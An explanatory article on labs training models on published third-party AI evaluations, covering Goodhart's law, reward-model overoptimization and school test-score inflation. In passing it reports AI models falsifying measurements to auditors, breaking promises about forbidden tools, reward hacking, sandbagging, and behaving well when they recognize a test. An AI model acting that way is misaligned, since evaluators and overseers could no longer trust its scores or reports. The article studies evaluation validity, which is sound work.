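# What happens to third-party AI evaluations when labs train on them

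## What does it mean to use an outside test as a training reward?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test written or run by an organization other than the model's developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Outside evaluators examine what those models can do and how they behave, often before release. Some evaluators publish their tests. A developer can use a published test to score its own models. It can also train its next model on the test, using the score as the reward, which is the quantity that training is designed to increase.

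Labs use an outside test as a training reward through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task several times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score used this way is the training reward. If the reward comes from a test of honesty, the model may become more honest, or it may get better at that test while behaving much the same everywhere else. The score could be equally high in both cases. This problem is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

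### Who writes the tests

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, mostly measures capability. Its best-known figure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete with a given reliability. Apollo Research looks for deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, tested before its release in 2025, would submit falsified measurements to auditors and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested for sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the job of coding assistant inside an AI lab and confirmed no instance of sabotage.

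Academic and nonprofit researchers also write suites, two of which recur below. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents MASK, a test of honesty built at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of 510 harmful behaviors to measure how often an attack gets a model to misbehave. Any lab can also run Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model, the auditor, plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

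Developers and the US government both rely on the results of outside tests. Several companies voluntarily let outside evaluators test models before deployment, to provide what Apollo Research calls external assurance of a model's safety and security. In June 2026 the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release under a voluntary framework built on such access, as Callahan reported in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. Evaluators who test a model before release can report their results while the developer can still change it. UK AISI, for example, ran its sabotage tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

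### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will lie for its employer. The evaluator invents a job-training charity and gives the model the role of office assistant there. A spreadsheet in the charity's files shows that 61 of last year's 200 trainees found work. The director asks for a letter to the main donor about last year's results, and mentions that the grant is up for renewal and that the donor expects more than half of trainees to find work.

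This story is the task, or item. The environment is the files and the mail program, which the model can read and alter. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, carries its commands to the environment and returns the results. The scorer, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a grader, may examine the transcript (the full record of the attempt) or only the outcome. These can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

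For the charity letter, the evaluator could use the scorer from MASK (Ren et al.). MASK counts a reply as a lie when the model's statement under pressure differs from its belief, defined as the answer it gives consistently without pressure. The evaluator therefore also asks the model several times, in neutral words, how many trainees found work. A judge model extracts a figure from the letter and from each neutral answer, and a program compares them. If the model consistently answers 61 but the letter claims 120, the letter counts as a lie. The honesty score for the whole suite is 1 minus the share of items on which the model lies.

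### The same parts as a reward

Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a reinforcement learning environment as containing a task, a set of actions, a surrounding context that determines what the actions do, and a grader, which is nearly the same as the list above. They report that the same environment and task can be used for training or benchmarking, and an employee of one supplier estimated that demand for training use was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a software library in which the same code runs the attempts and computes the scores for both training and evaluation.

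After Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, was published, its developers were surprised to find people running reinforcement learning on it, as they recall in Harbor's *Motivation*. They then built Harbor, a framework that makes such uses easier. In a public recipe, Thinking Machines Lab's *Harbor RL*, one command downloads the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the next starts training a model on them with the test results as reward. The same page has a script for evaluating a model on those tasks. The recipe shows that training on the benchmark is easy, but nothing in it suggests that anyone hides this training when reporting scores. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which links training environments to UK AISI's evaluation software, lists held-out episodes as material for testing after training. Still, a free suite is tempting because commissioned tasks are expensive. Barber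 and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, so a thousand would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

Suppose the lab now trains the model on the charity scenario. The model writes the letter four times. It gives the true figure in one letter and claims in the other three that most trainees found work, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. A common family of algorithms compares attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, the honest letter scores 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it, so the update makes letters like the honest one more likely and letters like the others less likely. If all four letters had made the false claim, their scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The lab repeats this process over many scenarios.

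A fifth letter might be warm and full of anecdotes but contain no figure. MASK does not count an evasive reply as a lie, so this letter would earn the full reward if the lab used 1 − P(Lie). That rule is defensible for measurement, because Ren and colleagues set out to study false statements rather than omissions, and they report evasions separately. Evasions and similar replies were common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, and no model they show was explicitly honest on more than 46%, so over a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies were neither. A reader of the results can see both rates, but the training algorithm receives only the reward, which is the same for an evasive reply as for an honest one. A careful lab would notice this and penalize evasion, which would mean writing a different scorer, because the original was good enough for measurement but not for training.

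### What the score is supposed to mean

Honesty cannot be measured directly, as height can. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American professional associations AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score, for the use they intend to make of it. Strictly speaking, then, validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores for some purpose, not to the test itself. The charity suite's scores might support the conclusion "This model seldom lies under pressure at work" in March but not in June if the lab trained on the suite in April, even with every word of the suite unchanged.

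Many AI tests have questionable validity even before anyone trains on them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers single out tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and give "harmlessness" as an example.

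One kind of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure is that its scores don't simply track some other quality. MASK does fairly well by this standard. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60), so the honesty score doesn't simply measure general knowledge.

The same contrast separates capability tests from behavioral evaluations. A capability test measures how much a model can do, while a behavioral evaluation measures what it does in a given situation, which Ren and colleagues call its propensity. Training affects the two differently. A model that solves a hard, unfamiliar mathematics problem must have had the skill, unless it had seen the answer before or found a shortcut. A current model already has the skill to write "61 of 200", so the charity test is useful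 only for what the graded letter predicts about other letters, which nobody is grading. Training can change the graded letter without changing the others.

### Degrees of use

"Training on the test" covers several practices, and a score survives some of them much better than others. In rough order of pressure, a lab can:

1. Read the results, and perhaps look for the cause of a bad one.
2. Choose between checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training, by their scores.
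3. Train on look-alike scenarios, in which an assistant comes under pressure to misreport something, with a format and a scorer of the lab's own.
4. Train on the same task type: a known fact, a pressing request and a neutral question, as in the suite, but with a museum's attendance in place of a charity's trainees.
5. Train on the items themselves.
6. Use the suite's own grader as the reward.

The second practice, using test scores to choose which checkpoint to ship, is ordinary. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists it among the decisions developers make from benchmark results. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score a little. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally honest, and each would avoid lying in 70% of scenarios if tested on an unlimited number of them. On a 500-item test, chance typically moves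 each score about two points up or down. If those errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average.

HarmBench has a stricter rule. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of their behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and require that nobody tune an attack or a defense on the 410 or on behaviors "semantically identical" to them. That rules out the fifth practice and the nearest cases of the fourth. They also recommend held-out classifiers, which are graders that played no part in development, because several earlier studies had evaluated methods on the same metric those methods optimized. Ren and colleagues took a similar precaution with MASK, publishing 1,000 items and holding back 500 to track overfitting.

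The sixth practice is the worst because it trains the model toward the grader's mistakes. On a sample of 150 examples, MASK's automated pipeline agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. If the errors are roughly random, they barely affect comparisons between models. In training, however, any kind of dishonest letter that the judge wrongly passes gets the same reward as an honest one and becomes more common. A lab can train on a test this way without having the original items. In the Petri audits described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the auditor invents a new scenario each time and the judge rates the worst behavior in it from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The researchers used those ratings for auditing, but a lab could reverse the scale and use them as a reward.

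### OpenAI's list of hazards

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI advises outside evaluators to state whether a test supports the claim that a model has a capability, that safeguards withstand an attack, or that one system beats another under equal conditions. It also advises them to check for five hazards.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that the test's author did not intend. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, treats reward hacking in training and in testing as the same problem, and judges a solution by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. Refusals can hide a model's ability. Contamination means that test items, answers or close variants were in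 the training data or available to the model during the test. Broken problems have faults such as missing files or wrong answer keys. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI's list of hazards suits capability tests, where refusals and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) could make a model look weaker than it is. On a behavioral evaluation, both can raise the score instead. HarmBench counts a refusal as a success, and a model that recognizes the test has reason to behave better than usual. OpenAI does not claim to address this problem, and a footnote leaves open how third parties should evaluate claims about misalignment or propensity.

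OpenAI's definition of contamination covers only the fifth practice above, most of the fourth and perhaps some of the third. Picking the checkpoint with the best score adds no test items to the training data. Nor does using the suite's grader to reward a model on scenarios the lab wrote itself, provided they are not close variants of the suite's items. An evaluator could therefore check for contamination, correctly find none, and still be scoring a model that had trained for weeks against the evaluator's own grader.

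## Why can a score say less after a model has been trained on it?

A model's score on a test has two parts. The construct part reflects how strongly the model has the quality being tested, and the test-specific part reflects everything else that affects the score. For the charity letter, the construct part is how rarely the model lies under pressure in workplace tasks generally. The test-specific part includes the judge model's blind spots, familiarity with letters to donors, and a habit of leaving figures out. The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it rewards gains in both parts equally. How much of a higher score reflects real improvement in the tested quality then depends on which part training can raise more easily.

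### How much of a gain is real

In the first example, a lab uses the honesty suite only to select a model, shipping the top scorer among 100 candidates that never trained on the suite. On average, the candidates would avoid lying in 70% of all workplace scenarios, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 4 points. The part of each score that is specific to the test also has a standard deviation of 4 points and is unrelated to honesty.

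If the honesty part and the test-specific part of the score both follow a normal distribution, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The best of 100 draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 14 points, above the mean, so the winner scores about 84%. Its true rate is about 77%, so half of its lead over the mean comes from honesty and the other half is specific to the test.

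The variances (squared standard deviations) determine this split. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that for independent, normally distributed parts the expected real share of a gain is

Var(construct) / [Var(construct) + Var(test-specific)].

When honesty and the test's error have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real. The ten checkpoints in the previous section were equally honest, so none of the gain was real. Selecting by a flawed score is still worth doing. The lab gained 7 points of honesty, compared with the 10 it would have gained with a perfect test, but it would be wrong to report the model's honesty as 84%.

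Training changes a model's weights rather than drawing from a pool. The simplest method, steepest ascent, moves the weights in whatever direction raises the score fastest. Suppose they can move in two independent directions. A unit of movement in the first raises the construct part of the score by 1 point, and a unit in the second raises the test-specific part by 2 points. Steepest ascent moves in proportion to these slopes, so it goes twice as far in the second direction, and each unit there also adds twice as many points. The test-specific part therefore gains 4 points for every point the construct part gains, which makes the real share 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a unit in the second direction added 3 points instead of 2, the real share would be 10%.

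This calculation assumes that the slopes stay constant, which is reasonable only for small changes. It also assumes that the weights can move equally easily in every direction, although practical training algorithms rescale their steps. Finally, it assumes that the two directions don't overlap. If much of what helps on the suite also makes the model more honest elsewhere, the real share is above 20%. If the two directions conflict strongly enough (more than 120 degrees apart in this example), honesty falls while the score rises. The factor of two is only an illustration.

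Much the same arithmetic applies to selection and training. If the test-specific part varied twice as widely as honesty among the 100 candidates, the real share under selection would also be 20%. The real share is likely to be smaller under training because the ratio of the test-specific part to honesty is likely to be higher. Candidates made without reference to the suite differ in test-specific ways only by accident, whereas the training algorithm moves the model toward anything that raises the score. Leaving figures out of letters may also be a much smaller change to a model than becoming honest.

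The assumption of a normal distribution also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. Suppose one candidate in 200 has some trick that earns full marks however honest or dishonest it is. The chance that at least one candidate has the trick is 39% among 100 candidates and 99% among 1,000. A lab that searches 1,000 will therefore almost certainly release a model with the trick, whose honesty is on average no better than the 70% the lab started from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. This example would be strong if models with the trick also lied more than the rest.

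### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. Taken literally, the familiar version is too strong, because in the examples above the score became a target and between a fifth and a half of the gain was still real.

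Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

The 100-candidate example shows *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The student with the highest mark in a large exam is probably both able and lucky, and would probably get a lower mark on a resit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, because a higher mark still indicates a better student, though the difference in ability is smaller than the marks suggest.

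*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose an exam board builds a marking program from ordinary essays, among which the longer ones are usually better. A student who submits forty rambling pages then gets top marks, though none of the essays the board used was that long. Gao and colleagues had seen the same problem in language models, which produced very long answers after optimization even where a short one was preferable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

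*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a score by means that don't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose results are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, that reason for the correlation weakens, and a score on one test probably predicts the other less well. The teacher could also change the marks. Training on the honesty suite can have the same effect as teaching to the test, because a high score that used to come from honesty can now come from practice with the suite.

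*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. The teacher who changes marks is an example if a school authority uses those marks to judge the teacher. Manheim and Garrabrant draw this distinction in a footnote. A lab that trains on its own AI test and is then misled by the result has a causal problem, but if it trains on an outsider's test to publish a better score, the outsider has an adversarial one. The model could also be the adversary, if it recognized the test and behaved well to avoid being changed.

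A fall in score from a familiar test to a new one could come from any of the four forms. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore treats them as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its mechanism as well as its symptoms. If errors are purely regressional and their variance is known, an evaluator can correct the score with the formula above, but no such formula can correct for a trick the evaluator hasn't discovered. The lab's actions are also evidence, because selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms, while the causal form requires someone to intervene, as a lab does when it trains on the suite.

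### The overoptimization curve

The standard experiment on this subject, from 2022, studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human checking, so the company optimizes a cheaper proxy. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize such a proxy before quality suffered. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

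They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, with no change to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the training reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they began, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 nats (units of information) for the best of 100. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward *R* followed these formulas:

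Best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly errors offset that improvement. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see what looked like steady progress.

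Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons generally did better. The larger of two language models started from a higher gold reward but overoptimized no more than the smaller. Penalizing a model for moving away from the starting model, a common precaution, only had the same effect as stopping training early.

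Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline by itself, because under the variance formula the gold reward always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The gold reward was also a model's output, so the experiment did not measure any difference between it and what people want.

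Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formulas. *Direct alignment* methods train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well.

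The most true quality a proxy can deliver depends on how much information went into it, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, for a simplified model, that the largest possible gain grows like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, more optimization can't raise the largest possible gain and may do harm. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*. They did not test human preferences or actual training of a language model.

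Because of the logarithm, a developer who wants to double the best achievable gain has to raise the number of comparisons to about its fourth power. If all the comparisons bear on every prompt, 1,000 of them justify about 7 nats of optimization, and 300,000 justify only about 13. These figures don't apply directly to a behavioral suite of a few hundred items, which is not a set of preference comparisons. But the suite probably contains limited information about honesty, and once a lab has used that up, further training on the suite can improve only the test-specific part of the score.

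*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selecting among outputs by a proxy score. As selection gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wahi's simplest counterexample is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that optimization systematically drives models toward whatever the evaluator fails to detect.

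Training may also have no useful early phase. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward that responded to surface features. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the answers used more citations and legal jargon, and the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed near zero, so the real share of the gain, as calculated earlier, was close to zero throughout.

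The theoretical worst case is bleaker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than an agent that knows nothing, while one of suitably limited capability does better. Those conditions describe very powerful agents in complex environments, a very different case from a lab tuning a chatbot on a published suite. But the result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that some optimization against a flawed measure can be better than either none or a great deal.

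### Selecting by a test and training on it

A lab with a test for misalignment can add the test to training, or it can save the test for the end and discard any model that fails. In a March 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argued that the second plan is not just a gentler version of the first.

Suppose 10% of candidate models are aligned, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Of 100 candidates, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the lab trains against the test, which teaches misaligned models to pass without making any of them aligned. If their pass rate rises to 90%, 81 misaligned models pass along with the 9 aligned ones, and a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before it took the test.

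| | Candidates | Pass when the lab only selects | Pass when the lab trains on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Chance that a passing model is aligned | | 50% | 10% |

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% depends on the assumption that any misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. If so, the smallest change during training that makes the model pass leaves it misaligned.

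MacDermott's analogy has two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Both use the same test, but Bob gives people a reason to pass it and time to prepare.

Selection requires the lab to train more models, because only 18 of the 100 candidates pass. On average, it should expect to train between five and six to get one it can keep. Selection also can't improve a poor test. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

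The calculation also treats each candidate as an independent draw from a pool with a known share of aligned models. A commenter on the post objected that alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose the lab thinks it equally likely that its methods yield aligned models 20% of the time and that they never do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only about a 19% chance, because the failures are evidence that the lab's methods never work. An evaluator who hears about the pass should ask how many models failed before it.

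The main reply to MacDermott is that repeated selection is also optimization, though a weaker form. A developer whose model fails usually looks at what went wrong and adjusts the training recipe, rather than trying another idea at random. After enough rounds, the recipe fits the test even though no model was trained on it. MacDermott agrees that developers can overfit to a test they use only for selection, but argues that this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting through training.

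The formula for best-of-*n* gives one reason to think that selecting models by a score distorts it less than training on it does. If candidates are independent, picking the best of 10 models shifts the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats, and picking the best of 100 shifts it by at most 3.6. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many candidates, and few labs can afford a hundred full training runs. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from where the last one ended. Selection isn't safer at the same KL divergence, though. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-*n* both improved and overoptimized the model at smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did. Selection distorts the score less only because it can't shift the outcome as far, and this advantage shrinks when candidates are cheap and the test's owner doesn't limit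 how often a lab may query it.

Revising a prompt takes less work than retraining a model, and it can also inflate a score. Wahi describes a production system that revised a model's written instructions and scored each revision with a judge model. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because it made the model use vocabulary that the judge scored higher. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change. Most of the apparent improvement was specific to the judge, even though the model's weights had stayed the same.

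Selecting also amounts to training if a lab selects a model's outputs and then trains on them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used an independently trained reward model to choose among a model's answers, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen ones. This reduced one form of misalignment in 15 of 20 runs, by about half a percentage point, but systematically amplified sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. MacDermott's argument applies to a lab that uses the test to discard whole models, but not to one that uses it to filter its training data.

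A more fundamental objection is that training on a test might make more of the models aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate among aligned models to that among misaligned ones. Selection leaves the prior odds at 1 to 9 and keeps the ratio at 9, which gives even odds. Training may reduce the ratio to 1, but it could also improve the prior odds. If it made 60% of candidates aligned, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% under selection, even though the test no longer distinguished aligned models from misaligned ones.

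The reply is right that the post's 10% figure doesn't always hold, and the reply doesn't claim that training usually raises the share of aligned models. Whether it does is an empirical question that the test used in training can't answer, because the pass rate after training is 90% whether 60% of the candidates are aligned or 10%.

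## What happened to school test scores when teaching was aimed at the test?

Education researchers met this problem when American states and school districts began rewarding and punishing schools for their test scores. Scores could rise because pupils had learned more of the subject or because teachers had learned more about the test. To tell which, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for and that has few consequences. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) defines score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the improvement in mastery warrants. The usual evidence for it is that scores rise faster on the main test than on the audit test.

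Most American audits use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils every few years. It covers a broad range of material and produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an early audit in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the paper, until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. It published its results as grade equivalents, which express a score as the school year and month in which it is typical. A score of 3.7, for example, is average for a third-grader in spring.

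In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. That year, the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result on the identical test, even though scores on Test B had recovered.

Low effort on a test that didn't count can't explain much of the gap. The researchers gave another group of pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same plan, a few weeks after the real one. Scores on the two forms were within one month or two percentile points of each other, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small effect of low effort.

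If the researchers had audited the scores using only the parallel form, a fresh version of Test B, they would have wrongly concluded that the scores were sound. Among pupils who took both Test B and Test C, the median in mathematics was at the 67th national percentile on Test B but the 51st on Test C. Teachers had apparently prepared their pupils for tests like Test B, rather than for its particular questions. The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but used other kinds of question, some of them open-ended, and calibrated it in two other districts to allow for its harder format. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

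The reading results were less consistent. Reading scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Schools also differed too much for a single adjustment to correct the district's published scores. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, one of them by more than three years, while a few did slightly better on Test C.

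### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its state assessment, KIRIS (Education Week, 1998). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined whether the gains were real. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's scores on the national NAEP test did not rise at all. In mathematics, the state's NAEP scores rose about a quarter as much as its KIRIS scores. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

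In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results counted toward teachers' and principals' evaluations. The state released the questions after each sitting, and the next year's test was similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four-year gains on TAAS and NAEP. White fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. If NAEP is the better measure of reading, the real share of their gain, in the sense of the previous section, was about 42%. The gap between gains on the two tests was wider for black and Hispanic pupils. As a result, the difference between white and black pupils' scores shrank quickly on TAAS, while on NAEP it was larger and grew slightly.

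Klein and colleagues also had data from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test. Correlations usually become stronger when researchers compare school averages, because individual errors cancel out. Here the correlation fell to 0.02, so a school's average on TAAS mathematics was useless for predicting its average on the open-ended test. School averages on the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, as would normally be expected. The 20 schools were a small and unrepresentative sample from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. But the pattern is consistent with schools differing widely in how much they prepared pupils for TAAS.

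In 1996–97, Chicago attached serious consequences for pupils and schools to its own test, while Illinois continued to give a low-stakes state test. Brian Jacob found in a 2005 study that scores on the city's test rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Among younger pupils, the policy produced no improvement on the state's test. Jacob analysed individual questions and attributed the gains to test-specific skills and greater effort. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more pupils back a year, and took time from science and social studies, which carried no consequences.

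### Why preparation inflates scores

In Koretz's explanation, a test samples its subject, or domain, because nobody can examine all of third-grade mathematics in an hour. Its users then draw conclusions about the whole domain from the sample. This works well while little depends on the scores, because pupils who are good at the tested parts tend to be good at the rest. Once officials judge schools by the scores, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the tested parts. Performance on those parts can then improve while the rest does not, and the sample no longer represents the domain. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, credit Koretz with showing that evidence that a test is valid when little depends on the scores is not enough to justify using it for accountability.

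Koretz and Béguin make this more exact by treating a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning everything that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element improves slightly (formally, the partial derivative of the score with respect to that performance). Each also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion. Scores can become inflated wherever the two weights differ. In a broad subject, most of the elements that matter to the conclusion never appear on the test. Other elements, such as skill with a particular question format, raise the score but have an inference weight of zero.

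Teachers can exploit these differences only if they are predictable, and they often are. For example, a test writer may always draw straight-line graphs that slope upward and cross the vertical axis above zero, though pupils should learn to read other graphs too. Some of the repetition is deliberate, since similar questions make it easier to keep scores comparable from year to year.

In 2001 Koretz, Daniel McCaffrey and Laura Hamilton sorted test preparation into seven kinds. Teaching more, working harder and teaching more effectively raise pupils' knowledge as well as their scores. Cheating, for example by correcting pupils' answer sheets, raises only the scores. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can raise both or only the scores.

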